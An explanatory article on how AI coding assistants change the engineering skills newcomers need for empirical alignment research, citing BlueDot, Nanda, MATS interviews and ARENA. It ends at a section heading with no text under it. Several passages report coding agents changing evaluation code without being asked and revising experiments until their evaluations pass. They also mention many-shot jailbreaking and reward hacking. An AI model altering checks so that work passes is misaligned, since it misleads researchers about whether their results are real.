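# AI coding assistants and the machine learning engineering barrier for newcomers to alignment research

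## What alignment experiments require and what coding assistants now do

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and how to tell when they don't. Some researchers work on theory, using definitions and proofs. Others run experiments on existing models, mostly the large language models behind chatbots. They train a model, question it or look inside it, and measure how often it misleads people or does something else its developers did not want.

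Those experiments are computer programs. For years, anyone who wanted to run one first had to learn machine learning engineering, the practical work of getting models, data, training runs and measurements to work in code. That kept out many newcomers from other fields, including some whose knowledge bears directly on the questions, such as psychologists who have spent their careers studying deception. Since about 2024, coding assistants, AI tools that write or edit code on request, have done much of the coding. People in the field disagree about whether this has shortened the ramp-up, the time from starting to learn to running sound experiments without close help.

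### One experiment, step by step

Suppose a researcher suspects that training a chatbot on pushy sales dialogues makes it more deceptive, even in conversations unrelated to selling.

The researcher first needs a model. A commercial one usually sits behind an API, an interface through which a program sends text and gets text back. Anyone who wants to train a model freely or read its internals normally downloads one whose weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) are public, and runs it on a rented graphics processor, or GPU. Doing this by hand meant connecting to a remote machine, installing compatible versions of the Python language and the PyTorch machine learning library, and calculating how much memory the model needed. A model of 7 billion weights at two bytes each needs 14 gigabytes just to store the weights. Training all of it in the standard way needs roughly 16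 bytes per weight, or 112 gigabytes, because the program must also store gradients and running averages. A typical research GPU had 80 gigabytes at most. There are workarounds, such as training a small add-on instead of the whole model, but a newcomer who had never heard of them got an out-of-memory error and didn't know how to get past it.

The experiment next needs two datasets. The training set contains the sales dialogues. The test set contains questions that the model can demonstrably answer correctly but has some reason to answer falsely, since a false answer is only a mistake if the model can't produce the right one. Writing these questions takes thought, and converting them into thousands of uniformly formatted records while keeping test questions out of the training set used to require writing Python.

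Then the researcher fine-tunes the model, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. The program runs a dialogue through the model, measures how improbable the model found each next token (a word or a piece of one), and nudges the weights in the direction that would have made the right token likelier. In symbols, the loss is L(θ) = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁; θ), and each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the weights and η for the size of the step. PyTorch works out the gradient ∇L automatically. The researcher had to write the loop around it, pick η, and debug the run when the loss refused to fall. (A cheaper version of the experiment skips training and just tells the model, in its prompt, to act like a pushy salesperson.)

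The researcher puts the test questions to both the fine-tuned model and the original and saves the answers. This takes thousands of requests, so the code has to send many at once and handle the ones that fail. If the experiment is about what happens inside the model, the code also records activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer. PyTorch stores these as tensors, arrays with separate dimensions for the dialogue, the position in the text and the internal coordinate, and it is easy to multiply along the wrong dimension.

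Reading thousands of answers is tedious, so a second language model usually grades them from written instructions while the researcher checks a sample. The engineering is routine but takes care, because the code has to extract a clear verdict from the grader's reply and handle answers that fit no category, such as refusals.

The last step is to compare the fine-tuned model with a baseline. Suppose it lies in 120 answers out of 1,000 and the original model lies in 90. The gap is 3 percentage points with a standard error of about 1.4, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 5.7 points. A careful researcher would also fine-tune another copy on honest dialogues of the same length, because any fine-tuning can disturb a model's earlier training. Any step can contain a silent bug, an error that makes the result wrong even though the program finishes normally.

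### What newcomers had to learn

Before 2024, entry guides treated nearly all of this as the newcomer's own job. Nanda and Smith wrote one for mechanistic interpretability, the part of alignment research that studies models' internal computations. They meant it to be reassuring and thought that most people wildly overestimate the skills required. They still listed as essential linear algebra (which they wanted readers to grasp deeply and intuitively), basic probability, and enough calculus to see that training a network is the chain rule applied repeatedly. They also included Python, the numerical library NumPy, and PyTorch, with a first goal of getting a simple linear regression to run on a GPU. They singled out tensor manipulation as the main source of trouble for beginners.

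Their hard exercise was to code and train a tiny version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They thought anyone who could do that basically understood the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. That was a fair inference in 2022, because there was hardly any way to produce the code without that understanding. They also told readers to stop studying early and start writing code, because people learn best by struggling with unexpected practical problems. Coding assistants make the inference weaker and spare newcomers many of those struggles.

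### From autocomplete to agents

The tools arrived in three stages. GitHub Copilot, which appeared in 2021, suggested the next line or function as a programmer typed. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and people began pasting in error messages and copying back the fixes. At this stage users still had to know what to ask for and where to put the answer, so the tools mostly helped people who could already program.

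Code editors such as Cursor, released in 2023, have a built-in language model. At first they could rewrite a highlighted passage, and over the next year or so they became able to change whole files, and several files together, from a single instruction. A user could now ask for "a script that fine-tunes this model on that dataset" and get one, but usually still had to run it and fix any crashes themselves.

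Coding agents took over that part as well. An agent edits files, runs programs, reads the errors and tries again without a person at each step. Cognition announced one called Devin in March 2024, and Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. This makes a large difference for the sales-dialogue experiment, because an agent can recognise the out-of-memory error, switch to one of the workarounds and restart the run while the researcher is away.

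Alignment researchers adopted these tools early. At the start of 2025, John Hughes and Ethan Perez called code-assisting tools essential to their projects in *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*. Hughes was an independent researcher working with Perez, a mentor at MATS, which trains newcomers under established alignment researchers. They wrote with people starting MATS in mind. They recommended Cursor, at $20 a month, as the best value on their list. Devin, at $500 a month, impressed them less because it had got stuck on a routine code check while using the wrong version of Python. They still thought a similar tool would probably run automated research in the future.

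The rest of Hughes and Perez's advice shows how much engineering a researcher still needed at that point. They wanted newcomers to be comfortable with the terminal, version control and a debugger, and to learn the Python techniques for sending many requests at once. Speed mattered too, because Perez gave "getting ideas to work quickly" 70% of the weight when judging what makes a strong collaborator. Yet the code itself could be very short. Researchers first tried out many-shot jailbreaking, which breaks a model's safety training by filling its prompt with examples of bad behaviour, in a notebook of about 50 lines. The hard part was knowing what to write, which takes an idea worth testing and engineering knowledge that assistants now supply in quantity.

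### What agents can do as of late 2026

The usual measure for agents is the 50% time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do timed software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve to the results. If the chance of success on a task that takes a human t hours is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b log t)), the horizon is the t at which a − b log t equals zero.

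In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, reached about five hours, and two and a half months later Opus 4.6 reached about twelve, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). By then METR was running out of long tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added harder tasks. Cotra estimates that the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were still rising fast and getting harder to measure. Some of these abilities continue to grow exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom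 America, 2026).

The trend in these figures seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. AI wrote practically all the code for that check, which is itself a small example of what coding assistants now do. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI, so the early jump from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the later one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. These problems matter little for the sales-dialogue experiment. If the twelve hours for Opus 4.6 were too high by the full factor of 2.3, the horizon would still be a little over five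 hours, and a competent engineer would need less than that for most of the individual steps.

Two other limits matter more. First, a model's chance of success at its 50% horizon varies from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and of the tasks roughly that long, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A newcomer may be unable to tell in advance which kind of task they have given it. Second, METR's tasks are unusually clean, in that they are self-contained and a program can score them. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole. Loading and fine-tuning a model are much like METR's tasks, but deciding what should count as a lie in the test set takes judgment, and Newsroom America reports that models are still weaker at such tasks than at coding.

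People working with agents also benefit from better models. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the organisers randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with the newer Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to make as much progress as those with Opus 4.6 made in eight. Because everyone had an AI, the result reflects the pace of improvement within 2026 and doesn't measure how much an assistant helps someone who has never fine-tuned a model.

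### Who the field wants, and what people disagree about

Not everyone in alignment research runs experiments, and MATS has a vocabulary for the difference. An Iterator runs experiments on an existing research agenda. A Connector creates new agendas, and an Amplifier multiplies other people's work, for instance by managing a team. The terms come from 31 interviews with researchers, funders and heads of organisations in the winter and spring of 2024, which Kidd, in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, introduces. Demand centred on Iterators. Safety teams at the big AI companies wanted them more than Amplifiers, by MATS's ranking, and organisations with fewer than ten staff preferred them even to machine learning engineers. Only groups of ten to thirty people put Amplifiers first. (MATS held another 23 interviews in late 2025.)

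Coding assistants should change the Iterator's job most, because it was the one that required machine learning engineering skill to enter. Some researchers conclude that newcomers should let the model write the code, start on real experiments at once and spend the time they save on the research itself. Others think newcomers still need engineering skill, because someone who can't follow the code can't reliably tell whether the result is real. Still others think agents are taking over the work of running experiments, in which case newcomers could become Iterators sooner, but agents would soon be doing the job.

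Much of this depends on empirical questions. One is what an outsider with an assistant can produce compared with a trained engineer. If the gap is still wide, there is little reason to skip the training. Another is how well newcomers understand code they didn't write, now that they can have a working GPT-2 without the struggle that Nanda and Smith prescribed. A third is whether they can catch a silent bug, when neither the program nor the assistant gives any warning. The last is whether research judgment, the skill of choosing questions, designing experiments that can answer them and reading the results, is now scarcer than engineering skill. If it is, newcomers from other fields may bring more of what alignment research lacks than they used to, at least until models acquire that judgment too.

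## The case for letting the model write the code

BlueDot Impact's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* makes this case most plainly. Sam Dower wrote it in March 2026 for people doing BlueDot's 30-hour research sprint, in which graduates of its free online AI safety courses carry out and publish a small project. To vibe-code is to describe what a program should do and let a model write it, without going through the result line by line. Dower tells participants to use AI for all of the coding. He 

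felt guilty about this at first, as if it were cheating, and wants newcomers to get over that feeling.

The main reason to let AI write the code is to save time. Dower thinks 30 hours is too short to learn both engineering and research, so participants should train only their research judgment, which Dower calls research taste. It only develops over many rounds of experiments. Each round takes hours when people code by hand, and AI could cut that to minutes.

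In a separate guide for software engineers, BlueDot Impact recommends spending at least a full day on the write-up, which leaves about 22 of the 30 hours for experiments. Suppose, for illustration, that each experiment takes five hours to code and one hour to run and think about. A participant would finish three. If AI cut the coding time to 15 minutes, they would finish 17. Even if they spent an extra hour checking each experiment, they would finish nine, so the argument from time doesn't depend on skipping the checking.

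Dower also expects participants to go deeper and write more. Dower says "Nobody will be impressed by how 'human written' your code is", but that people will notice clear thinking. One project from the January 2026 sprint, which BlueDot Impact published, is a good example. Alexis Wang examined a sycophancy benchmark that gives a model a real moral dispute from Reddit, then the same dispute rewritten from the other person's side. A sycophantic model agrees with whoever is telling the story. Wang found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details, and that using only the faithful ones lowered the measured sycophancy rate by 13 percentage points. The project was worth doing because Wang thought to check the rewrites, which knowing PyTorch wouldn't have prompted.

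The last reason is that coding with AI is a skill worth practising. Dower expects models to be faster at coding than any participant "for the rest of your life", and says the most productive safety researchers already use them. This reason seems weaker than the argument from time. Dower suggests learning the skill by asking a model for tips, which suggests it doesn't take that long to learn, and the details change with every new tool. The ability to say exactly what an experiment should do will probably remain useful, but researchers needed that anyway.

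Dower agrees that participants must be sure the code runs the experiment they intended, and proposes that they ask the model that wrote it for a summary, then question the model until they feel sure that nothing is wrong. In the sales-dialogue experiment, a participant could ask good questions without knowing Python, such as which answers count as lies, what happens to refusals, and whether any test question also appears in the training data. But the answers come from the same model that wrote the code, and how well models catch their own mistakes is an empirical question. The participant also stops when they feel confident, and the code may still be wrong at that point.

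### Who the advice is for

Dower's advice sounds as if it would let anyone in. But BlueDot Impact's *Should you do an AI safety research / engineering project?* recommends projects to people who "can code". That doesn't have to mean professional experience. BlueDot asks that people feel comfortable completing a simple coding project on their own, and lists what they should be able to do:

- read and review code
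- debug errors and figure things out when they get stuck
- write basic functions and loops

BlueDot tells anyone who can't do this yet, and wants to do a technical project, to build those skills first. In late November 2026, BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* set a similar condition for applicants, who should be comfortable coding from a job or from a few finished projects. BlueDot suggests a written project to the rest, because its mentors help people scope and refine their ideas and don't teach coding. (It also encourages people who don't fit the description perfectly to apply anyway, and counts teachers and policymakers among its most impactful participants.)

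The two guides are consistent as advice to people who can read code and write a loop. These people can let the model write the code and still check the result when something seems off. They also have a weekly hour with an AI safety expert and about eight peers. Dower is advising people who already code on how to spend 30 hours, so the advice doesn't show that someone who has never programmed could do the same.

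The reasoning behind the guides is less consistent. If questioning the model were enough to establish that the code is right, BlueDot could drop the requirement that participants read code. The requirement makes more sense if questioning sometimes fails, or if agents still get stuck on problems that a person has to fix. BlueDot also says that a project builds some of the skills needed for technical interviews, which a participant who never touches the code may not learn.

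Even with the requirement, this is a much lower bar than the one Nanda and Smith set in their 2022 guide. A beginner can probably learn to read ordinary Python and write a loop in weeks. The organisers of *Hackathon*, an AI safety event for generalists and less technical people from other fields, set the bar lower still, telling participants that building doesn't require coding skills at all.

### Nanda's more qualified version

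Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the 2022 guide, now leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has mentored about 50 people. When Wiblin asked him in July 2025 how much AI could help junior people reach the frontier of a field faster than they could four years earlier, Nanda replied, "Oh, so much". In the full interview, which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published that September, Nanda says anyone entering a field without using language models is making a mistake. Models are bad at expert work but fairly good at junior-level work, which lowers the barriers to entry. They make errors, but so do junior people, so Nanda thinks perfect reliability is the wrong standard.

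Nanda nonetheless wants newcomers to write some code themselves. In September 2025 he recommended a course of study in three stages. Newcomers first spend at most a month, or about 200 working hours, on the basics, which include coding a simple transformer from scratch. They then spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that they work in sprints of one or two weeks, and drop each project at the end of its sprint unless it is going really well. A BlueDot graduate has typically spent 30 hours on a course before starting BlueDot's sprint. But Nanda is preparing people for research in one technical subfield, while BlueDot's sprint is partly a low-commitment way to find out whether they like the work.

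During the first month, newcomers should learn a few core techniques well enough to code them on a small model such as GPT-2 Small. They can look things up and get plenty of help from a model, as long as they can correctly explain how the technique works. One exercise Nanda sets is to build a happiness steering vector. The newcomer gets a language model to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them through GPT-2 Small, and averages the activations at a middle layer for each set. The vector is the difference between the averages, v = h̄(happy) − h̄(sad). Replacing the activations h with h + αv while GPT-2 Small generates text should make the text happier, and another model can judge whether it does.

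A newcomer can get this wrong in at least two ways without seeing an error message. The first token of a prompt has odd and often very large activations, so the averages should leave it out. The behaviour also depends heavily on α, so the newcomer has to try a range of values. Someone who has built a steering vector before knows to ask about both, but a newcomer who asks an agent for a happiness vector may get a program that runs whether or not it handles them correctly.

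Nanda's rule for when to code by hand depends on what the code is for. He says people working through a tutorial or learning a new library should write the code themselves and use a model only as a tutor, without copying and pasting, "because otherwise you won't understand it". Once they are doing research, he thinks AI should be central to how they code. He preferred Cursor for this because it makes the model's code easier to read, and he kept agents such as Claude Code for first drafts and code nobody would build on. If a model wrote most of the code for the key experiments, he recommends re-implementing them by hand before writing up the results, to check for silly bugs. This is a far stronger check than asking the model for a summary, but only someone who can write the code can do it.

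Kent Beck, a veteran programmer, has seen something like Nanda's approach work on software teams. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he describes junior developers who used to spend three hours working out which API to use and now spend 20 minutes evaluating options that the AI found. They use the time saved to learn, and become productive much sooner. Beck stresses that they aren't vibe coding, because they don't accept whatever the model produces.

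Some of Nanda's advice on tools has aged, as he expected. In November 2025, according to Willison (2026), coding agents became reliable enough for engineers to use every day. Two months earlier, Nanda had called Claude Code tempting but bad for learning and iteration. The claim about iteration may well be wrong by now. But his reason for learning by hand is about the newcomer's own understanding, so it would apply even if the agent never made a mistake.

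Nanda and Dower also disagree about what to learn first. Nanda sorts research skills by how quickly you find out whether you did well. Writing and debugging an experiment gives feedback within minutes or hours, deciding which experiment to prioritise takes weeks, and coming up with good research ideas takes months. He wants newcomers to start with the fast skills and mostly ignore research taste at first, borrowing ideas from a mentor or extending a published paper. Dower wants them to spend all 30 hours on taste. (BlueDot Impact itself tells software engineers that good taste takes months to develop.)

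Coding assistants strengthen Dower's side. If an experiment takes an hour instead of a day, newcomers find out sooner whether it was the right one to run, and they can start practising that choice earlier. But they learn whether a whole research idea was any good only when the project is over, and faster coding helps less there. Nanda noticed that his MATS trainees had become strikingly better within about six months, and he credits much of this to better models. This is one mentor's impression of people who could mostly read the models' output. He also reports that weak engineering is one of the most common reasons his team turns down otherwise promising researchers.

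### Experiments with the set-up already built

Another way to lower the barrier is to give newcomers an experiment that is already partly built. In 2025, a group of alignment researchers who had been working with coding agents proposed sandboxes, programming environments in which the core of an experiment already works and has tests. They had in mind researchers from other fields who want to know whether an idea from their own field applies to AI safety. These researchers could try the idea much sooner if they didn't first have to assemble unfamiliar software and datasets.

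The group built an example for sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a model's activations as a combination of a few features, each of which people can hopefully interpret. Roughly, a basic autoencoder turns the activations x into features f, reconstructs x̂ from them, and learns by minimising ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣfᵢ. The first term penalises bad reconstructions and the second penalises using many features at once. The sandbox contains the model, the training code and the evaluation. A neuroscientist with a theory about how neurons inhibit one another could replace the second term by changing a few lines and see what happens without understanding the rest.

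A sandbox also limits the agent to editing files on an approved list. This prevents a silent bug the group found, in which agents sometimes changed the evaluation code without being asked. While fixing a harmless error, such as mismatched tensor shapes, an agent might accidentally change how the program computed the score, making the result look much better or worse than it should have. The group also noticed that agents made small mistakes with PyTorch but serious ones with specialist interpretability libraries, which appear far less in their training data. Agents have improved a lot since, so this is probably less of a problem now.

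Someone still has to build the sandboxes. The group thought that people who know the field should do it, at least for now, and that the benefit could be many times the effort of a day's work. Newer tools automate this step as well. BlueDot Impact reports that in the January 2026 sprint, Faw Ali built two benchmarks from scratch, noticed the same boilerplate in both, and made a tool called Quaver that generates the code for a new benchmark from a plain-language description. Newcomers may find it convenient to generate their own set-up, but they no longer have an expert's assurance that the measurement works.

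Sandboxes work best for questions that their builders anticipated. For the sales-dialogue experiment, a sandbox could supply the fine-tuning, the baselines and the grading, and leave a psychologist to write the dialogues and the test questions, where their expertise is most useful. But if the psychologist suspected that the sandbox's definition of a lie was wrong, they would have to change a part of the sandbox that is meant to stay fixed.

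### What has to be true for this to work

The approach assumes that people can check code they couldn't have written. This is plausible because they can often test what a program does without reading it. The psychologist could run the finished pipeline on a model instructed to lie every time, and the measured rate of lying should be close to 100%. They could also read a random sample of answers and compare their verdicts with the grader's. If the grader is wrong in 10% of cases, the chance that 50 random answers include none of its mistakes is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If it is wrong in 1% of cases, the chance is about 60%, but an error rate that low is less likely to change the conclusion.

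Other bugs don't show up in the answers. If test questions have leaked into the training data, every transcript can look fine. Nanda gives the example of prompting a model in another model's chat format, which may lower its performance too slightly to notice easily and still corrupt the results. A newcomer can check for this without programming knowledge by comparing the model's score on a standard test with the published one, but they have to know that chat formats can go wrong. Asking another company's model to review the work helps somewhat, especially with Nanda's trick of telling it that you think the work is full of flaws, though it may then invent some. People who have written such code tend to know what to ask because they once made the mistakes themselves.

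The approach also assumes that people can learn research judgment without learning implementation. Some of Nanda's exercises support this. He suggests writing down a prediction of what a mentor will say before each meeting and comparing it with what they say, or reading a paper's introduction and predicting its methods and results before reading on. Neither involves code. Lab heads also direct good experiments for years after they stop programming, but most did the hands-on work first, so we can't tell from their example whether a newcomer could acquire the same judgment without it.

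## The case that newcomers still need engineering skill

Employers report that people who already have engineering skill get far more out of coding agents. This is one of the main findings from 23 interviews that John Teichman of MATS held with hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. If the employers are right, newcomers who skip learning engineering to save time also give up much of the benefit of these agents.

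MATS picked the organisations using its own knowledge of the field. It focused mostly on technical work and included AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety organisations, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Teichman conducted every interview and calls the report "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study". Another interviewer might have formed different impressions. But many of the interviewees hire or lead junior people, so they have probably seen what happens when juniors work with agents.

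### Why experienced engineers get more from agents

Some teams at the leading AI companies told Teichman that their processes had "completely changed" in three years. They are moving towards agents that build an entire feature on their own. A senior engineer reviews the agent's work, notices when the design is poor and tells the agent what to fix. Junior engineers often accept the code as it is and keep building on it, until someone has to rewrite all of it.

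Poor design can also make an experiment's result wrong. Suppose an agent writes the sales-dialogue experiment with two copies of the grading instructions, one for the fine-tuned model and one for the original. The researcher later decides that refusals shouldn't count as lies, and the agent changes only the first copy. If the original model refused 50 of the 1,000 questions, those refusals are still counted as lies. The true counts are 120 lies for the fine-tuned model and 90 for the original, but the program reports 120 and 140, which makes it look as if training on pushy sales dialogues made the model more honest. A senior engineer who saw the two copies would probably have asked for a single one.

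A good mentor could catch this, but Teichman's interviewees described the shortage of senior people who can supervise others as a major bottleneck, because each can take on only a few juniors before the quality of mentoring drops. Agents could make the shortage worse. Suppose a mentor has five hours a week to check experiments, and each takes an hour to check. The mentor can keep up with five newcomers who each finish one experiment a week, but with only one newcomer if agents let each finish five. Newcomers who can check their own experiments need much less of the mentor's time.

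Organisations therefore look for people who need little supervision. They rely most on having worked with a candidate directly, or on a strong reference from a trusted colleague. Teichman concludes that automation may raise the bar for entry because it makes the ability to judge AI-written code more valuable.

Technical teams still prefer Iterators, as they did in 2024. But most of the technical organisations Teichman interviewed expect Connectors, who create new agendas, to become more valuable within two years as AI does more of the daily experimental work. MATS told a reader that it hadn't formally checked how well the 2024 interviews had held up, but its impression was that AI companies still want Iterators while admitting that AI will largely replace Iterators' skills in a few years. These companies are already looking for Iterators with extreme research taste, or for people closer to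 a mix of Iterator and Connector.

This forecast complicates the case for learning engineering. Someone who spends a year becoming a good engineer to work as an Iterator may finish just as demand for that role is falling. Teichman expects the engineering skills of judging designs and checking AI-written work to become more valuable. People have mostly learned these by writing a lot of code, but that may not be the only way.

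The interviews also fit some jobs much better than others. At the leading AI companies, some engineers build safety measures into production models and must reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. That work takes senior software skills, and the companies mostly fill these jobs from their existing staff. A psychologist testing an idea in a 50-line notebook has far fewer design decisions to get wrong, and the bigger risk is that well-written code will measure the wrong thing.

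### When a bug looks like a discovery

In *The Engineering Foundations in Empirical AI Safety*, Zihao Liu discusses sociologists, biologists and policy analysts who use agents to build alignment experiments. Liu welcomes their perspectives but thinks many of their experiments lack basic engineering safeguards. The agent that writes the code to test another model for misalignment may also be misaligned itself, or just mistaken.

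A bug in safety research can look like a property of the model, whereas a bug in ordinary software usually breaks something that users notice. One of Liu's examples involves reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. If a bug sets every reward to zero, the model gets no useful signal and responds at random. Because it doesn't exploit the flaw, the researcher may conclude that their method for preventing reward hacking works. An experienced engineer who saw a reward of exactly zero throughout training would suspect a bug, but a newcomer who has just got the result they hoped for might never check for one.

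Liu also imagines a script that recognises refusals by searching for the word "cannot". The script would mark the refusal "I will not help you" as unsafe. This mistake is easier for an outsider to find, because anyone who reads a few of the answers can see it.

Liu thinks non-technical researchers tend to miss several standard practices. One is recording the exact versions of a program's dependencies, the outside libraries it relies on, such as PyTorch, so that others can install the same ones. An agent may install the latest versions without recording them. Months later, another researcher installs newer versions with different default settings, gets a different result, and can't tell whether the original finding was wrong. Researchers can also package the whole environment in a container, a frozen copy of the system software and libraries that runs the same way on another machine. METR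 built a platform called Vivaria that starts a fresh container for every evaluation.

Another is to record the configuration of each run, including the model, the dataset, the step size and the random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices). Liu describes a researcher with thousands of runs who finds a file called "results_final_v2.csv" and assumes the current code produced it, when it actually came from a run three weeks earlier, before an important bug fix. In the sales-dialogue experiment, the researcher could mistakenly compare a fine-tuned model graded by the corrected script with an original graded by the broken one. Experiment-tracking tools prevent this by automatically saving the settings with the results.

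Liu also wants programs built from parts that people can test separately. Agents often write code for the immediate task without a larger plan, so the reward calculation may end up inside the training loop, where nobody can run it alone. If the function that identifies lies is separate, the psychologist can test it on ten answers they already know how to classify. A script that only recognised "cannot" would fail that test within seconds.

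These practices are good advice, but newcomers may not need to become engineers to follow them. An agent can record versions, save configurations and split a program into testable functions if asked, so a newcomer may get most of the benefit from a checklist. The practices also have limits that a checklist won't reveal. A container reproduces a silent bug as faithfully as a correct result, and a test helps only if someone knows what the right answer is. The psychologist knows what a lie looks like but probably doesn't know what the activations at layer 12 should look like, so they can't easily tell whether the code has recorded layer 11 by mistake. Engineering knowledge seems hardest to replace in the parts of an experiment where a newcomer can't easily recognize a wrong result.

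Some of the errors Liu describes aren't really about engineering. Liu warns that an apparent jailbreak may be an accident of random sampling. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 2% of the time, regardless of wording. Someone who tries 100 wordings once each has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of at least one success, and may credit the wording. Liu recommends fixing the random seed, but that only reproduces the accident. Trying the successful wording another 50 times with different seeds would expose it. Many psychologists and epidemiologists have more practice with this sort of problem than software engineers do.

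Liu doesn't compare newcomers' error rates with engineers', and the detailed case studies come from experienced teams. METR's two methods for detecting reward hacking, for instance, both flagged many acceptable runs, so people had to review every flagged run by hand. Engineering skill didn't prevent these false alarms, though METR knew not to trust the methods.

The engineer and the newcomer also don't have to be the same person. BlueDot tells software engineers that they can contribute to safety research without deep machine learning expertise, because they can usually get the context they need by asking researchers good questions. Its examples include finding out why an evaluation partly failed overnight and getting a model's chat format and settings to match published results. Such failures can bias an experiment. For example, requests with long answers may time out and be dropped by the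 program. If lies tend to be longer than honest answers, the measured rate of lying will then be too low. A psychologist working with an engineer could do without much of this knowledge, but one working alone would have to rely on the agent for it.

### What ARENA tells its students

ARENA, a bootcamp in London that teaches machine learning skills for AI safety, used to tell students to do its exercises without GitHub Copilot. Its founder, Callum McDougall, has partly changed his mind. In *New ARENA material* (2026), he leans towards recommending that more people use language models to get through the material faster and complete only the exercises that seem worthwhile.

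The old rule was meant to make students understand the details of what they were building. McDougall gives the example of attention, the operation through which a transformer combines information from different tokens. Its standard form is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V are arrays computed from the tokens and d is the length of each row of Q and K. A language model also needs a mask that hides later tokens. Without one, the model has access to the token it is supposed to predict, so its training loss is misleadingly low. Someone who has written the mask themselves is more likely to be suspicious of an unusually low loss.

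McDougall still thinks some of this reasoning holds. He also argues that ARENA's exercises offer things a paper and Claude Code don't, such as tested code and an explanation of how each topic fits into the field. Above all, some exercises teach scepticism, because agents that keep revising an experiment may change its evaluation to make the experiment pass. In one exercise, students are given a failed steering experiment and have to work out what went wrong inside the model. They can use an assistant for much of the course and still get this practice.

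A 2025 graduate had already suggested a similar division of labour in *How to work through the ARENA program on your own*. The graduate recommends writing attention yourself and, when stuck, taking only the missing piece from the solution. The graduate also considers logging results important to learn, but says students can copy and remember the solution because it involves no interesting ideas. A commenter would go further and let a language model do the logging and plotting, then glance over the result. Dividing the work this way seems better than a ban, because students spend their time on the code whose mistakes they most need to recognise.

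ARENA still requires people to know how to program before they arrive. For its January 2026 cohort, it used a coding test in the style of Leetcode, a website of short programming puzzles. For the cohort that started in May, it again set a coding test and gave particular weight to Python skill. It received 571 applications, and 27 people started. They included epidemiologists, neuroscientists and particle physicists, and only four of the 26 who finished had worked as professional software engineers for more than a year. Even so, ARENA says it isn't a true entry-level programme. Participants still spent a day building GPT-2 from scratch, and one felt they had learned months of work in a few hours, though workflows for coding with agents were among the additions that participants most often requested.

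*A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, written by a MATS research manager who has been both a student and a teaching assistant at ARENA, argues that the programme teaches the wrong engineering skills. ARENA's exercises are small and come with ready-made tests and a single right answer. In real research, people code with language models, set up infrastructure and decide what to test, and nobody gives them the right answer. The proposal would replace most of the exercises with four one-week research sprints, one of which could have participants contribute to open-source software to develop taste for good code. An optional week beforehand would cover Claude Code, containers and how to estimate what hardware an experiment needs.

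James Hindmarch, who leads ARENA, expects that four weeks of sprints would teach more to people who had already learned the existing material. But he notes that people generally struggle to get through that material alone, and thinks early-stage participants would need at least as much help with less structured work. The two agree that it is hard to measure what participants would have learned otherwise. They disagree about whether people learn engineering judgment better from exercises or from projects in which an agent writes much of the code, but neither suggests that researchers can do without it.

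### Learning engineering by directing agents

People who favour letting the model write the code can accept nearly everything Teichman's interviewees said about senior engineers and still reject the conclusion that newcomers should learn to code by hand. Senior engineers learned to recognise bad code by building something badly and regretting it when they tried to change it six months later. With an agent, a newcomer can build a whole project in a day and try to change it the next, so they may learn from many more such mistakes in a year. BlueDot Impact already treats coding with AI as a skill to practise, and engineering judgment might develop along with it.

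Newcomers could plausibly learn to avoid tangled code by directing agents, because they notice when each change breaks something else. They are less likely to learn to catch silent bugs this way. If the program drops the longest answers and the newcomer publishes the result, they see no failure that would teach them to check next time. A year of directing agents could even make them more confident without making them better at catching these errors. Mentors can tell them what they missed, but the field is short of mentors.

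The interviews are also evidence about hiring, which is different from learning. An employer with many applicants and few mentors will choose the people who need the least help, whatever tools everyone uses. The high hiring bar therefore doesn't show how much engineering someone must know to run a sound experiment. It also doesn't show that juniors learn less with agents, since they could be improving faster than earlier juniors did and still be far behind the seniors.

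Teichman held the interviews around the time when, by Willison's account, agents became reliable enough for daily use, so much of the tangled code that interviewees had seen probably came from weaker tools. Newer agents should produce less of it, which would make a junior's uncritical acceptance less harmful. But newcomers would also get less practice at finding mistakes, and one whose agent is right 95% of the time may stop checking. Training programmes could make up for this by planting errors in an agent's code and showing learners afterwards which ones they missed, much as ARENA already does with its failed steering experiment.

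## The case that running experiments is ceasing to be a human job

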